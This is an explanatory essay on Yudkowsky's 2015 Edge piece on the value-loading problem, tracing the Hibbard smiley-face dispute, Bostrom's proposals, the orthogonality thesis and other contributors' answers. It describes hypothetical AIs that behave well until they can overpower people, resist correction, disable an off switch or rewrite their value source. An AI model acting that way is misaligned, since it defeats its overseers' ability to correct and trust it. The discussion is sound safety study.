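# Yudkowsky's 2015 Edge essay "The Value-Loading Problem"

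## The debates behind the essay, 2001 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) is a roughly thousand-word essay for general readers on how to give an advanced AI good goals. Yudkowsky was a research fellow and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. He argued that a highly capable AI will not arrive at good goals by itself, and that building one with good goals is likely to be technically difficult. He took the name of the problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The essay's main example, an AI that fills the universe with tiny smiley-faces, came from a dispute he began in 2003.

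The essay appeared in January 2015 on Edge.org, where the publisher and editor, the literary agent John Brockman, put one question a year to a large group of scientists, writers and artists. The prompt in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) noted that older arguments about whether computers can "really" think had given way to talk of superintelligence and existential risk, and it quoted Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI could end the human race. Brockman asked contributors to set aside science fiction and films and to answer "with rigor". He received 186 answers totaling about 131,500 words, or some 700 words each, and a book of them followed in October 2015. At that length, Yudkowsky's essay has little room to explain several terms and an old argument that it relies on.

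### Beliefs, preferences and expected utility

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky describes such an AI, like any other agent, by separating what it believes from what it prefers. Its world-model consists of its beliefs about what is true and what its actions would cause, expressed as probabilities. Its utility function is a rule that scores outcomes and so fixes what the agent prefers. Decision theory joins the two with the expected-utility rule: for each action, multiply the probability of every possible outcome by its utility, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest sum. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

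EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*),

where *w* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*w*) is that outcome's utility.

Suppose an agent's utility function simply counts smiling faces, dolls' faces included, and the agent can either tell jokes or try to build a machine that stamps out smiling dolls:

- Jokes, with a 90% chance of 10 smiles: 0.9 × 10 = 9
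- Dolls, with a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 smiles: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

The agent tells jokes. If it later becomes a good engineer and its chance of success with the dolls rises to one half, the second sum becomes 500,000 and the agent builds dolls, because a probability in its world-model has changed while its preferences have stayed the same.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

The smiling faces go back to *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the magazine *Computer Graphics* (Hibbard, 2001). Hibbard expected humans to build machines much more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years, and asked how people could live safely with them. He rejected rules like those Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligence might search them for loopholes like a clever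 lawyer. He reasoned that learning needs values to reinforce behavior, and proposed making love of all humans the machine's basic emotion.

Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recognizer permanently into a more complex machine as its source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced the machine's behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine could also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards. Hibbard saw a danger in making a single number, such as average happiness, the machine's only aim, because the deaths of unhappy people might raise that number. He wanted something closer to a mother's love, which attends to each child.

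Two years later the idea came up on SL4, an online mailing list. Yudkowsky, whose institute was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had challenged advocates of AI regulation to name one specific and enforceable rule. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. It required any learning machine above a certain computing power (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behavior would train the algorithm that detects happiness. Yudkowsky objected the same day, 29 May 2003, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply the next day. He wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy such a system, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the system would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace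 people with mannequins, or calculated that it could not win the fight.

This extends the doll example. Good early behavior is weak evidence about later behavior, because at first the system can get smiles only by pleasing people. A system that can foresee a fight with people also has a reason to keep pleasing them until it can win.

Hibbard thought that Yudkowsky had described a crude stimulus-response loop. He answered that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and that its model of the world would come to connect human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom and friends. He gave the example of babies, who start out valuing warmth, milk and smiles and grow a rich set of values about their mothers. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

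The baby is a good example of a mechanism that Hibbard had not specified. Children inherit a way of turning simple rewards into deep attachments, and nobody knew how to copy it. A better model of what makes people happy improves a machine's predictions but does not by itself change what the recognizer rewards. Hibbard had a stronger point when he complained that the same objection would work against any definition of value concrete enough to measure. Yudkowsky came to insist on much the same thing, saying that the problem was general and that Hibbard's proposal was a convenient published example of it.

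The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing. The draft used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. In the passage quoted in Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), molecular pictures of smiley-faces replace the mannequins and tile the galaxy. In his message of 5 June 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, which no smiley-face would fool. He had already revised the design in 2004, replacing the fixed recognizer with one that kept learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward.

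In his reply of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky argued that a larger or cleverer network would not help. At first the AI cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so no trainer marks one as a mistake. Once it can make them, the vast number of smiles it produces far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

On 7 June 2006, Hibbard replied by asking Yudkowsky whether he was alleging a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, the list's word for having goals that are good for people. Hibbard thought the smiley-face story unfairly mixed the two, because its machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a drawing from a person. He asked Yudkowsky to argue against a stronger design. Its machine would recognize humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people, and give unhappiness more weight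 than happiness.

Yudkowsky chose friendliness, arguing in his message of 12 June 2006 that telling a smile from a smiley-face is trivial because a simple comparison shows that the images differ. Sorting images into wanted and unwanted is not trivial, he argued, because the images themselves do not contain that information. In his last reply, on 15 June 2006, Hibbard argued that humans agree about such classifications well enough to understand one another. A capable learner rewarded for agreeing with humans would therefore learn their consensus, which is quite clear that a smiley-face is not a human. This is plausible for cases that people can inspect and label, and it is Hibbard's best argument.

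Yudkowsky's blog essay *Magical Categories* (2008) argues at length against Hibbard's 2001 proposal. It quotes the proposal and Hibbard's protest about smiley-faces, then tells a story about the US Army that Yudkowsky had never managed to trace and offered as a parable. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classifies another 100 photographs that they had held back, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

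Labeled examples leave a lot of room for such mistakes. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two groups. Any realistic set of labeled examples fits an enormous number of those divisions. Which one a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations to others, and that bias may not favor the division the trainer intended. Suppose the trainer labels three smiles good, and labels some frowns, cats, a car and a boat bad. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these examples, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley-faces. A superintelligence would see the difference between a smile and a smiley-face, but the examples give it no evidence that the difference matters.

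Hibbard's appeal to consensus has two problems. Human agreement is itself only a measurable proxy for what people want, and a machine rewarded for agreement might mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. New technology also creates cases that no earlier label covers. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. A machine could not learn what to decide about her from labeled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, because the considerations that bear on her case played no part in the labeling.

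Yudkowsky added an objection that would apply even if the machine learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would behave well while it was weak, but once it was strong enough, it could wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies of it.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, eventually conceded something close to this, writing that his AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still considered the smiley-face charge mistaken, and now moot. He had a basis for separating the two objections, because a machine that modifies people may still classify them correctly. But Yudkowsky's 2003 objection had begun with drugging people into contentment, which is one way of modifying them, so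 Hibbard conceded more of the original objection than he acknowledged.

### Bostrom's account of value loading

While this dispute concerned one proposal, Bostrom discussed the general problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. He thought capability control was at best a temporary help, because unless a superintelligence's makers planned to confine it forever, they would eventually have to rely on its goals.

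He defined value loading as the task of getting an artificial agent to pursue some value as a final goal, meaning for its own sake. Part of the difficulty is timing. An unintelligent system may be unable to represent happiness or justice, while a superintelligent one could represent them but might resist any change to its goals, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone replaces that goal.

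The makers also can't list every situation and the right response to each, since anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe has too many situations. They need a general rule, such as a utility function. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants to write a utility function that rewards happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment, only postpones the work, because the definition has to end in operations that the machine can carry out. He thinks people underestimate how hard this is for the same reason they underestimate how hard vision is, because they aren't aware of the immense amount of computation their brains do.

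He thought it was hopeless to write out a full set of human values by hand. Evolution had produced human values once, but an artificial version might produce a program that passes its makers' test without doing what they intended, and it might create minds that suffer along the way. Reinforcement learning, the framework Hibbard used, leaves the agent with one unchanging final goal, maximizing reward. A sufficiently capable agent could reach that goal by taking over the reward signal, a failure known as wireheading.

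Bostrom's method of associative value accretion addresses the question Hibbard had raised with his example of babies. Human genes build a brain that acquires the idea of another person's well-being from experience, rather than encoding the idea directly. The brain tends to attach value to that idea rather than, say, to the idea of a flowerpot. Bostrom doubted that engineers could copy a mechanism so closely fitted to human brains, and left open whether they could design an artificial substitute. In another method, motivational scaffolding, the makers give a young AI simple interim goals and replace them when it has concepts good enough to express the permanent ones. The danger is that the AI becomes powerful enough to block the replacement.

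Bostrom was most hopeful about value learning. Imagine that someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever the paper describes. The AI can guess at the contents from what it knows of people. It has a reason to find out more, and a reason to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Formally, the single utility function in the expected-utility rule gives way to many candidates, and the agent maximizes

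Σ P(*w* | *a*) × [Σ U(*w*) × P(U is the right function | *w*)],

where the inner sum runs over the candidate functions U. The hard part is to define "right". If the goal refers to the paper without fixing a time, for instance, the AI can overwrite the paper with something easier to achieve. Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with an early design of this kind, in which the AI treats its programmers' remarks about friendliness as evidence and not as definitions. Yudkowsky himself had moved on. He had told Hibbard in the message of 12 June 2006 that he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI*, his early treatise on the subject, that he would still call correct.

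Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky in the dispute with Hibbard. He wrote that a superintelligence should easily come to understand what people intend, but that it could understand them exactly and remain indifferent. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disagreed. *Superintelligence 20*, a January 2015 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him at length. Davis thought that understanding human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, and that an AI able to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. He could not see what would then be technically difficult about getting the AI to follow the morality it understood. He suggested naming a set of admirable dead people and instructing the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A member of the reading group replied that if the instruction identified those people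 through books, the AI could rewrite the books. Davis was assuming an AI that follows an instruction as its author intended, but Bostrom had asked how to build such an AI. In 2014 no machine could follow an instruction like Davis's in any sense, so neither man could test his view.

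## What the essay argues, January 2015

Yudkowsky's intended readers had probably never heard of the dispute with Hibbard, and the essay doesn't mention it. It opens with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Yudkowsky applies this rule to AI and calls it Sutton's Law. He argues that the most important issues concern superintelligence because that is where the "utilons" (an informal word for units of value) are, since more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world.

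### The stakes

Yudkowsky adds that Sutton's Law is not a forecast, and that his concern about superintelligence does not mean he expects it soon. Replying that it is decades away, or that current algorithms are not clearly heading toward general intelligence, does not answer him, because most of the future's value could still depend on superintelligence whenever someone builds it. He borrows a comparison from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. If an advanced alien civilization sent a radio signal saying it would arrive in sixty years, nobody would shrug, least of all parents. An earlier version of the comparison appeared in 2014 in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent that Russell signed with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In that version, the aliens say they will arrive in "a few decades", and humanity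 replies that it will leave the lights on.

The alien comparison is a good reply to people who think a distant date is a reason for indifference. It is a weaker reason to start work immediately, since the aliens have announced a date and nobody in 2015 knew when superintelligence would come, or whether it would. The Sutton analogy is about the size of the prize, which doesn't show that effort today would win any of it, a difficulty Yudkowsky takes up near the end of the essay.

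He then narrows the subject to value loading, because what an extremely capable agent wants "is probably what will happen". He gives no argument for this claim, though much of the essay depends on it. The claim assumes that the AI has lasting preferences, that it can turn intelligence into control of the physical world, and that no rival of similar power wants something else. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), provides some of the missing support. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unaltered, because these help with almost any goal. This explains why a capable AI would persist in what it wants, but doesn't show that it would prevail over other capable AIs. If there were several, the outcome could depend on how they bargain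 or fight.

### Why someone has to supply the goals

The essay next addresses why a superintelligence could not work out good goals for itself. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky restates this in terms of agents, saying that a utility function contains information that a world-model does not. He compares two futures a hundred million years away. In one, a civilization of strange and diverse minds, most of them happy most of the time, spans the galaxies. In the other, something has turned most available matter into paperclips. He argues that for any mind that prefers the civilization, one can trace where the preference entered the system and then describe a slightly different mind that prefers the paperclips.

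An invented case shows how this works. Two agents share every belief. Both think that a program of settling other stars has an 80% chance of leading to the civilization and a 20% chance of leading to the paperclips. Both think that a program of self-copying factories has a 10% chance of leading to the civilization and a 90% chance of leading to the paperclips. The first agent gives the civilization a utility of 1 and the paperclips 0, and the second agent does the opposite. Their expected utilities are:

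| | Settle other stars | Build factories |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = **0.8** | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
| Second agent | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = **0.9** |

The first agent settles the stars and the second builds factories. They agree on all the facts, including what people would say about the morality of each plan, so no experiment would resolve their disagreement.

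New facts do change what an agent wants in one sense. A reader commenting on Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a blog post about Hume and his critics, pointed out that someone who wants a glass of gin stops wanting to drink it after learning that the glass holds gasoline. But that person still wants gin, and Yudkowsky's claim is about underlying preferences like this one.

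The essay conflates Hume's Law, which is about which conclusions follow from which premises, with the separate question of whether a belief can move an agent to act. Bostrom had distinguished the two. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He drew support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, but his argument did not depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

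The tracing argument proves little by itself, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a much longer article he edited for the website Arbital. Some process in a person's head produces the judgment that 2 + 2 = 4, and one can equally well describe a mind in which that process gives 5, but nobody would conclude that such a mind could be a brilliant engineer. The article's better argument is that one can change an agent's preferences without damaging its predictions. In the table above, the agents have different utilities but the same probabilities. An agent that got its sums wrong, by contrast, would miscount the parts for its factories. The article also imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem.

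This is a good case that such minds are possible, with some odd exceptions. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending the orthogonality thesis, grants that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent whose goal is to be an idiot has a motive to become less intelligent. But the argument gives no reason to think that training tends to produce paperclip-lovers. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Yudkowsky is fairly careful here, writing only that people "may need to ensure" that the first sufficiently advanced AI has the right utility function.

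The mere possibility of a superintelligence that respects humans is limited comfort to optimists too. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence such a goal. According to the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant probability that only some goals would remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. Goals friendly to humans might not be among them.

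### The moral rationalist's objection

A moral rationalist would answer that the second agent has missed the fact that a happy civilization is better than paperclips. On this view, a fully rational agent would see this and act on it. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who tied morality to reason. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines a version from the mathematician Olle Häggström. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths, a capable enough mind can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be a duty is motivated to do it (a view called moral internalism). If all three hold, a superintelligence would know what is right and have a motive to do it.

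Philosophers take these premises seriously. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward the view that objective moral truths exist, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism.

Dung replies with the example of the amoralist, someone who understands ethics very well and doesn't care. A professor might write excellent papers on moral philosophy, for instance, and feel no pull to act accordingly. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgments. They would have to say the same about an AI that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but the AI would be just as dangerous without genuine moral judgments.

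Bostrom had already distinguished intelligence from full rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Yudkowsky's step requires only that kind of intelligence, so the objection doesn't refute it.

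The philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion is harder to dismiss because it concerns what is likely. He proposes that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on the same capacities as learning to respond to the world in general, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If so, intelligent systems would tend to acquire moral sensitivity as they learned, though there could be exceptions. Dung answers that moral understanding does not bring moral motivation. That is right about understanding, but it doesn't settle which motives a system acquires as it learns. Dung also leaves open whether many different reward functions, the rules that score a system's behavior in training, could produce an AI able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, an AI's abilities would put some limits on its goals.

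Even if all rational minds converge on the same values, people might not benefit. Oxford University Press's post imagines superintelligences that discover a cosmic purpose in which humans don't matter and reluctantly set them aside. Yudkowsky does not rule out an AI that reasons about morality for itself, but he says its makers would first have to define the framework for that reasoning, because an accurate model of reality and excellent planning would not provide one.

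### Why the right goals are hard to supply

Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI can have any goal, its makers can't count on giving it a good one, because they get what they programmed, which is not necessarily what they wanted. He isn't worried about machines that come to resent humans. His example is the smiley-face story from his dispute with Hibbard, retold for an inductive value learning algorithm, which infers what is valuable from labeled examples. The trainers label happy, smiling people as high in value, and the method appears to work until the AI is smart enough to invent molecular nanotechnology.

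The following numbers are invented. Trainers label 1,000 events. In 600 of them people are happy and smiling, and the trainers mark these as good. In the other 400 people are miserable and nobody smiles, and the trainers mark these as bad. One rule that fits is "people are happy", and another is "smile shapes exist". Both rules get all 1,000 labels right. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence are

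odds after = odds before × P(evidence | first rule) / P(evidence | second rule).

Both rules predict every label perfectly, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the trainers hold back 200 of the events as a test, both rules pass it.

The AI can now cure a painful disease or, if it has the technology, assemble molecular smiley-faces:

| | People made happy | Smile shapes made |
|---|---|---|
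| Cure the disease | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Assemble smiley-faces | 0 | 10^20 |

Until the AI can build molecules, the cure scores highest under both rules, and the trainers see a success. After that, the cure still scores highest under the happiness rule, but under the shape rule the smiley-faces score a hundred trillion times higher.

An AI that is uncertain which rule is correct might still make the smiley-faces. Suppose it uses each rule's count as its utility and assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the shape rule being correct. The cure scores a million under either rule, so its expected score is a million. The smiley-faces have an expected score of 10^–9 × 10^20 = 10^11, so the AI makes them. A designer could prevent this by capping the scores or by making the AI ask its trainers first.

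Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report that MIRI announced on 29 January in *New report* (2015), that it is harder than it sounds for an AI to ask its programmers what matters. It could spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and might not ask about brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. Taylor and colleagues (2016) later included a version of this problem in a list of eight research topics. They asked how to train a system to notice and report cases that its training data leave highly under-determined.

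Soares also explains why the smiling objects are so small. Hibbard's proposal in effect scores the number of things that show happiness, regardless of their size or moral worth. With a fixed supply of matter, halving the size of each object doubles the number, so a system that maximizes the number makes the objects as small as possible. Soares quotes Russell's general statement of the problem, which is that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

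Patching the AI's goal does not remove the pressure toward unintended solutions. If the makers require real humans, the AI may drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains. Soares gave a real case of a simple search finding a solution that nobody expected. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and the algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. This supports the claim that optimizers exploit features their makers overlooked, but it is not evidence about what a system trained on examples of human happiness would learn to value.

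The invented example is also unfair to the learner because it provides only labels. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, which would let an AI infer some values from others as well as from behavior. If an AI knew that people like their friends' smiles because they want their friends to be happy, it would have good reason to discard the shape rule. If de Font-Reaulx is right, a thousand labels and a good model of people could be enough to work out what the trainers meant.

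The AI would still have to adopt what it had worked out as its own goal. Soares points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. He describes a possible "do what I mean" design that would extract the operator's preferences from a model of the operator and act on them. But the designers would have to specify how to extract those preferences, and it might be easier for the AI to change what the operator wants than to provide it.

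### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky says the problem looks technically difficult, though he doesn't call it unsolvable. He warns that people may have to solve it correctly the first time they build something smarter than themselves, and writes that anyone who knows the field should respond to that prospect with "terrified screams". He also argues that it matters little whether nice or bad people build the first advanced AI if the nice ones don't know how to make a nice AI.

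Soares gives some reasons why there might be only one try, though the essay itself does not. A test is likely to omit whatever the trainers forgot to put in the training examples. A system that knows its operators would disapprove of its goals may behave well until it leaves the test environment, as Yudkowsky warned in 2003. It may also resist correction by deleting the part of itself that learns from training.

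Yudkowsky concedes that the algorithms of 2015 were not smart enough to show most of the difficulties he foresaw, so researchers could not test solutions to them. He still wants researchers to start as early as possible, and names the research priorities of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark helped lead, as one step.

How alarming this is depends on the systems built between the AI of 2015 and superintelligence, and the essay hardly discusses them. If some of them are capable enough to show these failures but weak enough for people to correct, researchers will get practice before they have to get a superintelligence right. The smiley-face story is a reason not to rely on this, because the weaker system in it behaves well and gives researchers no early failure to learn from.

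Yudkowsky ends the essay by calling value loading "extremely unsolved", with no full solution proposed even in principle. The book version makes the same argument but drops "extremely". In the opening, it also removes the word "apocryphal" and says that Sutton "reportedly" gave his answer. It hyphenates the title as "The Value-Loading Problem", as does MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

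### What the essay leaves out

Yudkowsky wants "good" outcomes, meaning ones that benefit intelligent life over the long run. He doesn't want humans to rule forever, and sees no particular reason why silicon-based intelligence should always be the slave of the carbon-based kind. He hopes for a "diverse cosmopolitan civilization".

Yudkowsky doesn't say whose idea of good the AI should follow, or who would decide. Soares asks whether children, animals, future people and past people count, and how to settle conflicts between their preferences. He also warns that even a superintelligence that did what its operators wanted could put humanity's future in the hands of a tiny group. Yudkowsky's remark about nice and bad people applies only while nobody knows how to load values, because once someone does, it matters a great deal who loads them.

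Yudkowsky also does not discuss whether makers could build an AI that accepts correction, which Soares calls corrigibility. Soares considered it essential and knew of no complete proposal for achieving it. If an AI were corrigible, its makers could correct mistakes in its first set of values, so there would be less need to get everything right on the first try.

Finally, Yudkowsky assumes that an advanced AI will maximize something. He writes of a utility function "whose maximum pinpoints that outcome", and his example AI fills the universe with smiley-faces because more of them is always better. In a footnote, Soares mentions an alternative, a "limited optimization" system that would not push so hard in any direction. He calls it a promising avenue for research but does not pursue it in the report.

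## How other Edge contributors answered in 2015

Several other contributors discussed questions that Yudkowsky's essay leaves out, such as whether people could restrain a powerful AI or correct it later. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro mentioned on his website, in *Edge Essay* (2015), that contributors did not see each other's responses before submitting their own, so these answers were not replies to Yudkowsky.

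### Whether good goals come with intelligence

Omohundro (2015) shared Yudkowsky's premise, writing in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* that a rational agent's goals are "completely separable" from how it reasons and what it believes. Like Bostrom, he thought that most goals would lead a system to the same intermediate goals, which he called "rational drives". Such a system would try to stop people from turning it off, copy itself, and acquire computing power and money. He expected systems to act on these drives in harmful ways unless their designers built in human ethical values.

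The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Yudkowsky that intelligence does not determine goals, but he saw this as a reason not to worry. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that fears of computers running amok are a waste of emotional energy. He thought such fears project the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. In his view, some primates got their taste for domination from natural selection, and intelligence alone would not give it to a computer. He also saw no reason why an AI would want to disable its safeguards.

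Omohundro's drives suggest an answer. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the parcel. If nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.95, and disabling it has an expected utility of 1. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though it has no desire to dominate. Its designer could add a penalty for tampering with the switch, but the robot might then hide from the person who wants to press it.

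Pinker considered an AI so clever at reaching one of its goals, such as obtaining energy, that it overrides another, such as human safety. He dismissed the worry because he expected progress to be slow enough for engineers to design precautions. His optimism therefore depends mainly on the pace of progress and little on the separability of goals.

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015) denied that machines have goals. In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, he argued that wanting arose in living things because it helped them survive, whereas a computer "doesn't care about anything". He added that a computer could become a threat only if it made choices that violated its programmer's wishes, which would require something like free will. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) similarly wrote in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that computers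 don't mind being switched off.

Baumeister's argument confuses what programmers wish with what they program. The AI in the smiley-face story needs no free will to violate its makers' wishes, because it does so by doing what they built it to do. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives much the same reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that a machine without consciousness cannot have a real motive to kill anyone. MIRI answered that a system could come to treat people as resources or competition simply by carrying out the actions its planning algorithm ranked highest.

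S. Abbas Raza, founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, also thought that only Darwinian evolution could give a machine purposes of its own. In his Edge essay *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, he considered building an AI either by combining many specialized programs or by copying the structure of the human brain. Either way, he expected the makers to end up choosing its values. He wrote that one could "simply program such values into an AI" and prevent it from changing them. Raza was assuming a solution to a problem that Yudkowsky calls unsolved. Preventing changes would also preserve any mistakes the makers had made in writing down the values.

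Two contributors expected intelligence to lead to good conduct. Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, wrote in *Distributed Collective Intelligence* (2015) that thinking machines "will eventually follow ethical principles". He thought they would probably learn that it is good to cooperate and to consider others. He preferred that machines evolve their own ethics, because human principles had failed to end crime and war. But cooperation is useful to an agent only while others have something to offer it, and a machine far more capable than people might need little from them. Helbing also called the machines' future ethics "superior" without saying by what standard.

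Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, gave a more specific reason in his Edge answer, *Engines Of Freedom*. He suggested that intelligent behavior may come from a drive to maximize future freedom of action, the range of futures an agent can still reach. A machine with this drive would avoid destructive acts, because they are hard to reverse and so reduce that freedom. It would also understand human feelings, because it would need people's help with some of its goals.

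If Wissner-Gross is right, intelligence does come with a goal, but that goal isn't obviously safe. People who can switch a machine off limit its freedom, so it has a reason to stop them. He also described wealth as a measure of freedom, so his machine would try to acquire resources, as Omohundro's would. He seems to have had some doubts, since he recommended "for safety" that designers consider making machines maximize humanity's freedom instead of the machines' own.

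### Learning values by watching people

Stuart Russell offered the most developed proposal for giving machines good goals. He wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had worked on maximizing a given utility function and treated the choice of function as somebody else's responsibility. Russell objected that people expect one another to learn both how the world works and what is desirable, and he wanted machines to do the same.

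He suggested using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine learns how to obtain it. In the inverse version, the machine observes someone's behavior, assumes the person is acting according to some reward function, and infers that function. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is, and when. The robot's role is to help bring about what people value, and it doesn't learn to want coffee for itself.

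Russell gave five reasons for optimism. There is plenty of data about what people do and, crucially, about their attitudes to what others do. Machines can share what they learn, to the extent that people have values in common. Companies have an economic incentive to solve the problem, because household robots and self-driving cars need much of the human value system. Learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Finally, designers could start a machine with very broad uncertainty about what people value and make it averse to risk. It would then have long conversations with people and study their literature and history before taking any serious action.

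Behavior provides evidence missing from the labels in the smiley-face story. In the earlier invented example, no label could distinguish the rule "people are happy" from the rule "smile shapes exist". Suppose the machine watches parents who have a free hour and can either take a child to the park or print a thousand smiley-face stickers. If parents value happiness, they would choose the park 90% of the time, and if they value smile shapes, they would choose it 1% of the time. Each trip to the park would then multiply the odds in favor of the happiness rule by 90.

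The machine then has to choose between curing the disease, which scores a million under either rule, and assembling 10^20 molecular smiley-faces, which score only under the shape rule. It begins by giving the two rules equal probability, treats the parents' choices as independent, and maximizes the expected score:

| Trips to the park observed | Probability of the shape rule | Expected score of the smiley-faces | Choice |
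|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^19 | Smiley-faces |
| 5 | 1.7 × 10^–10 | 1.7 × 10^10 | Smiley-faces |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10^–16 | about 23,000 | Cure |

Eight observations are enough here, but the machine will choose the smiley-faces again if it becomes able to make 10^30 of them, which is why Russell's aversion to risk matters. A machine that judged each action by its worst score under any plausible rule would choose the cure from the start, because the smiley-faces score zero under the happiness rule. But applying that policy strictly could leave the machine unable to do anything, since nearly every action looks bad under some conceivable set of values. Asking people which values to discard would help.

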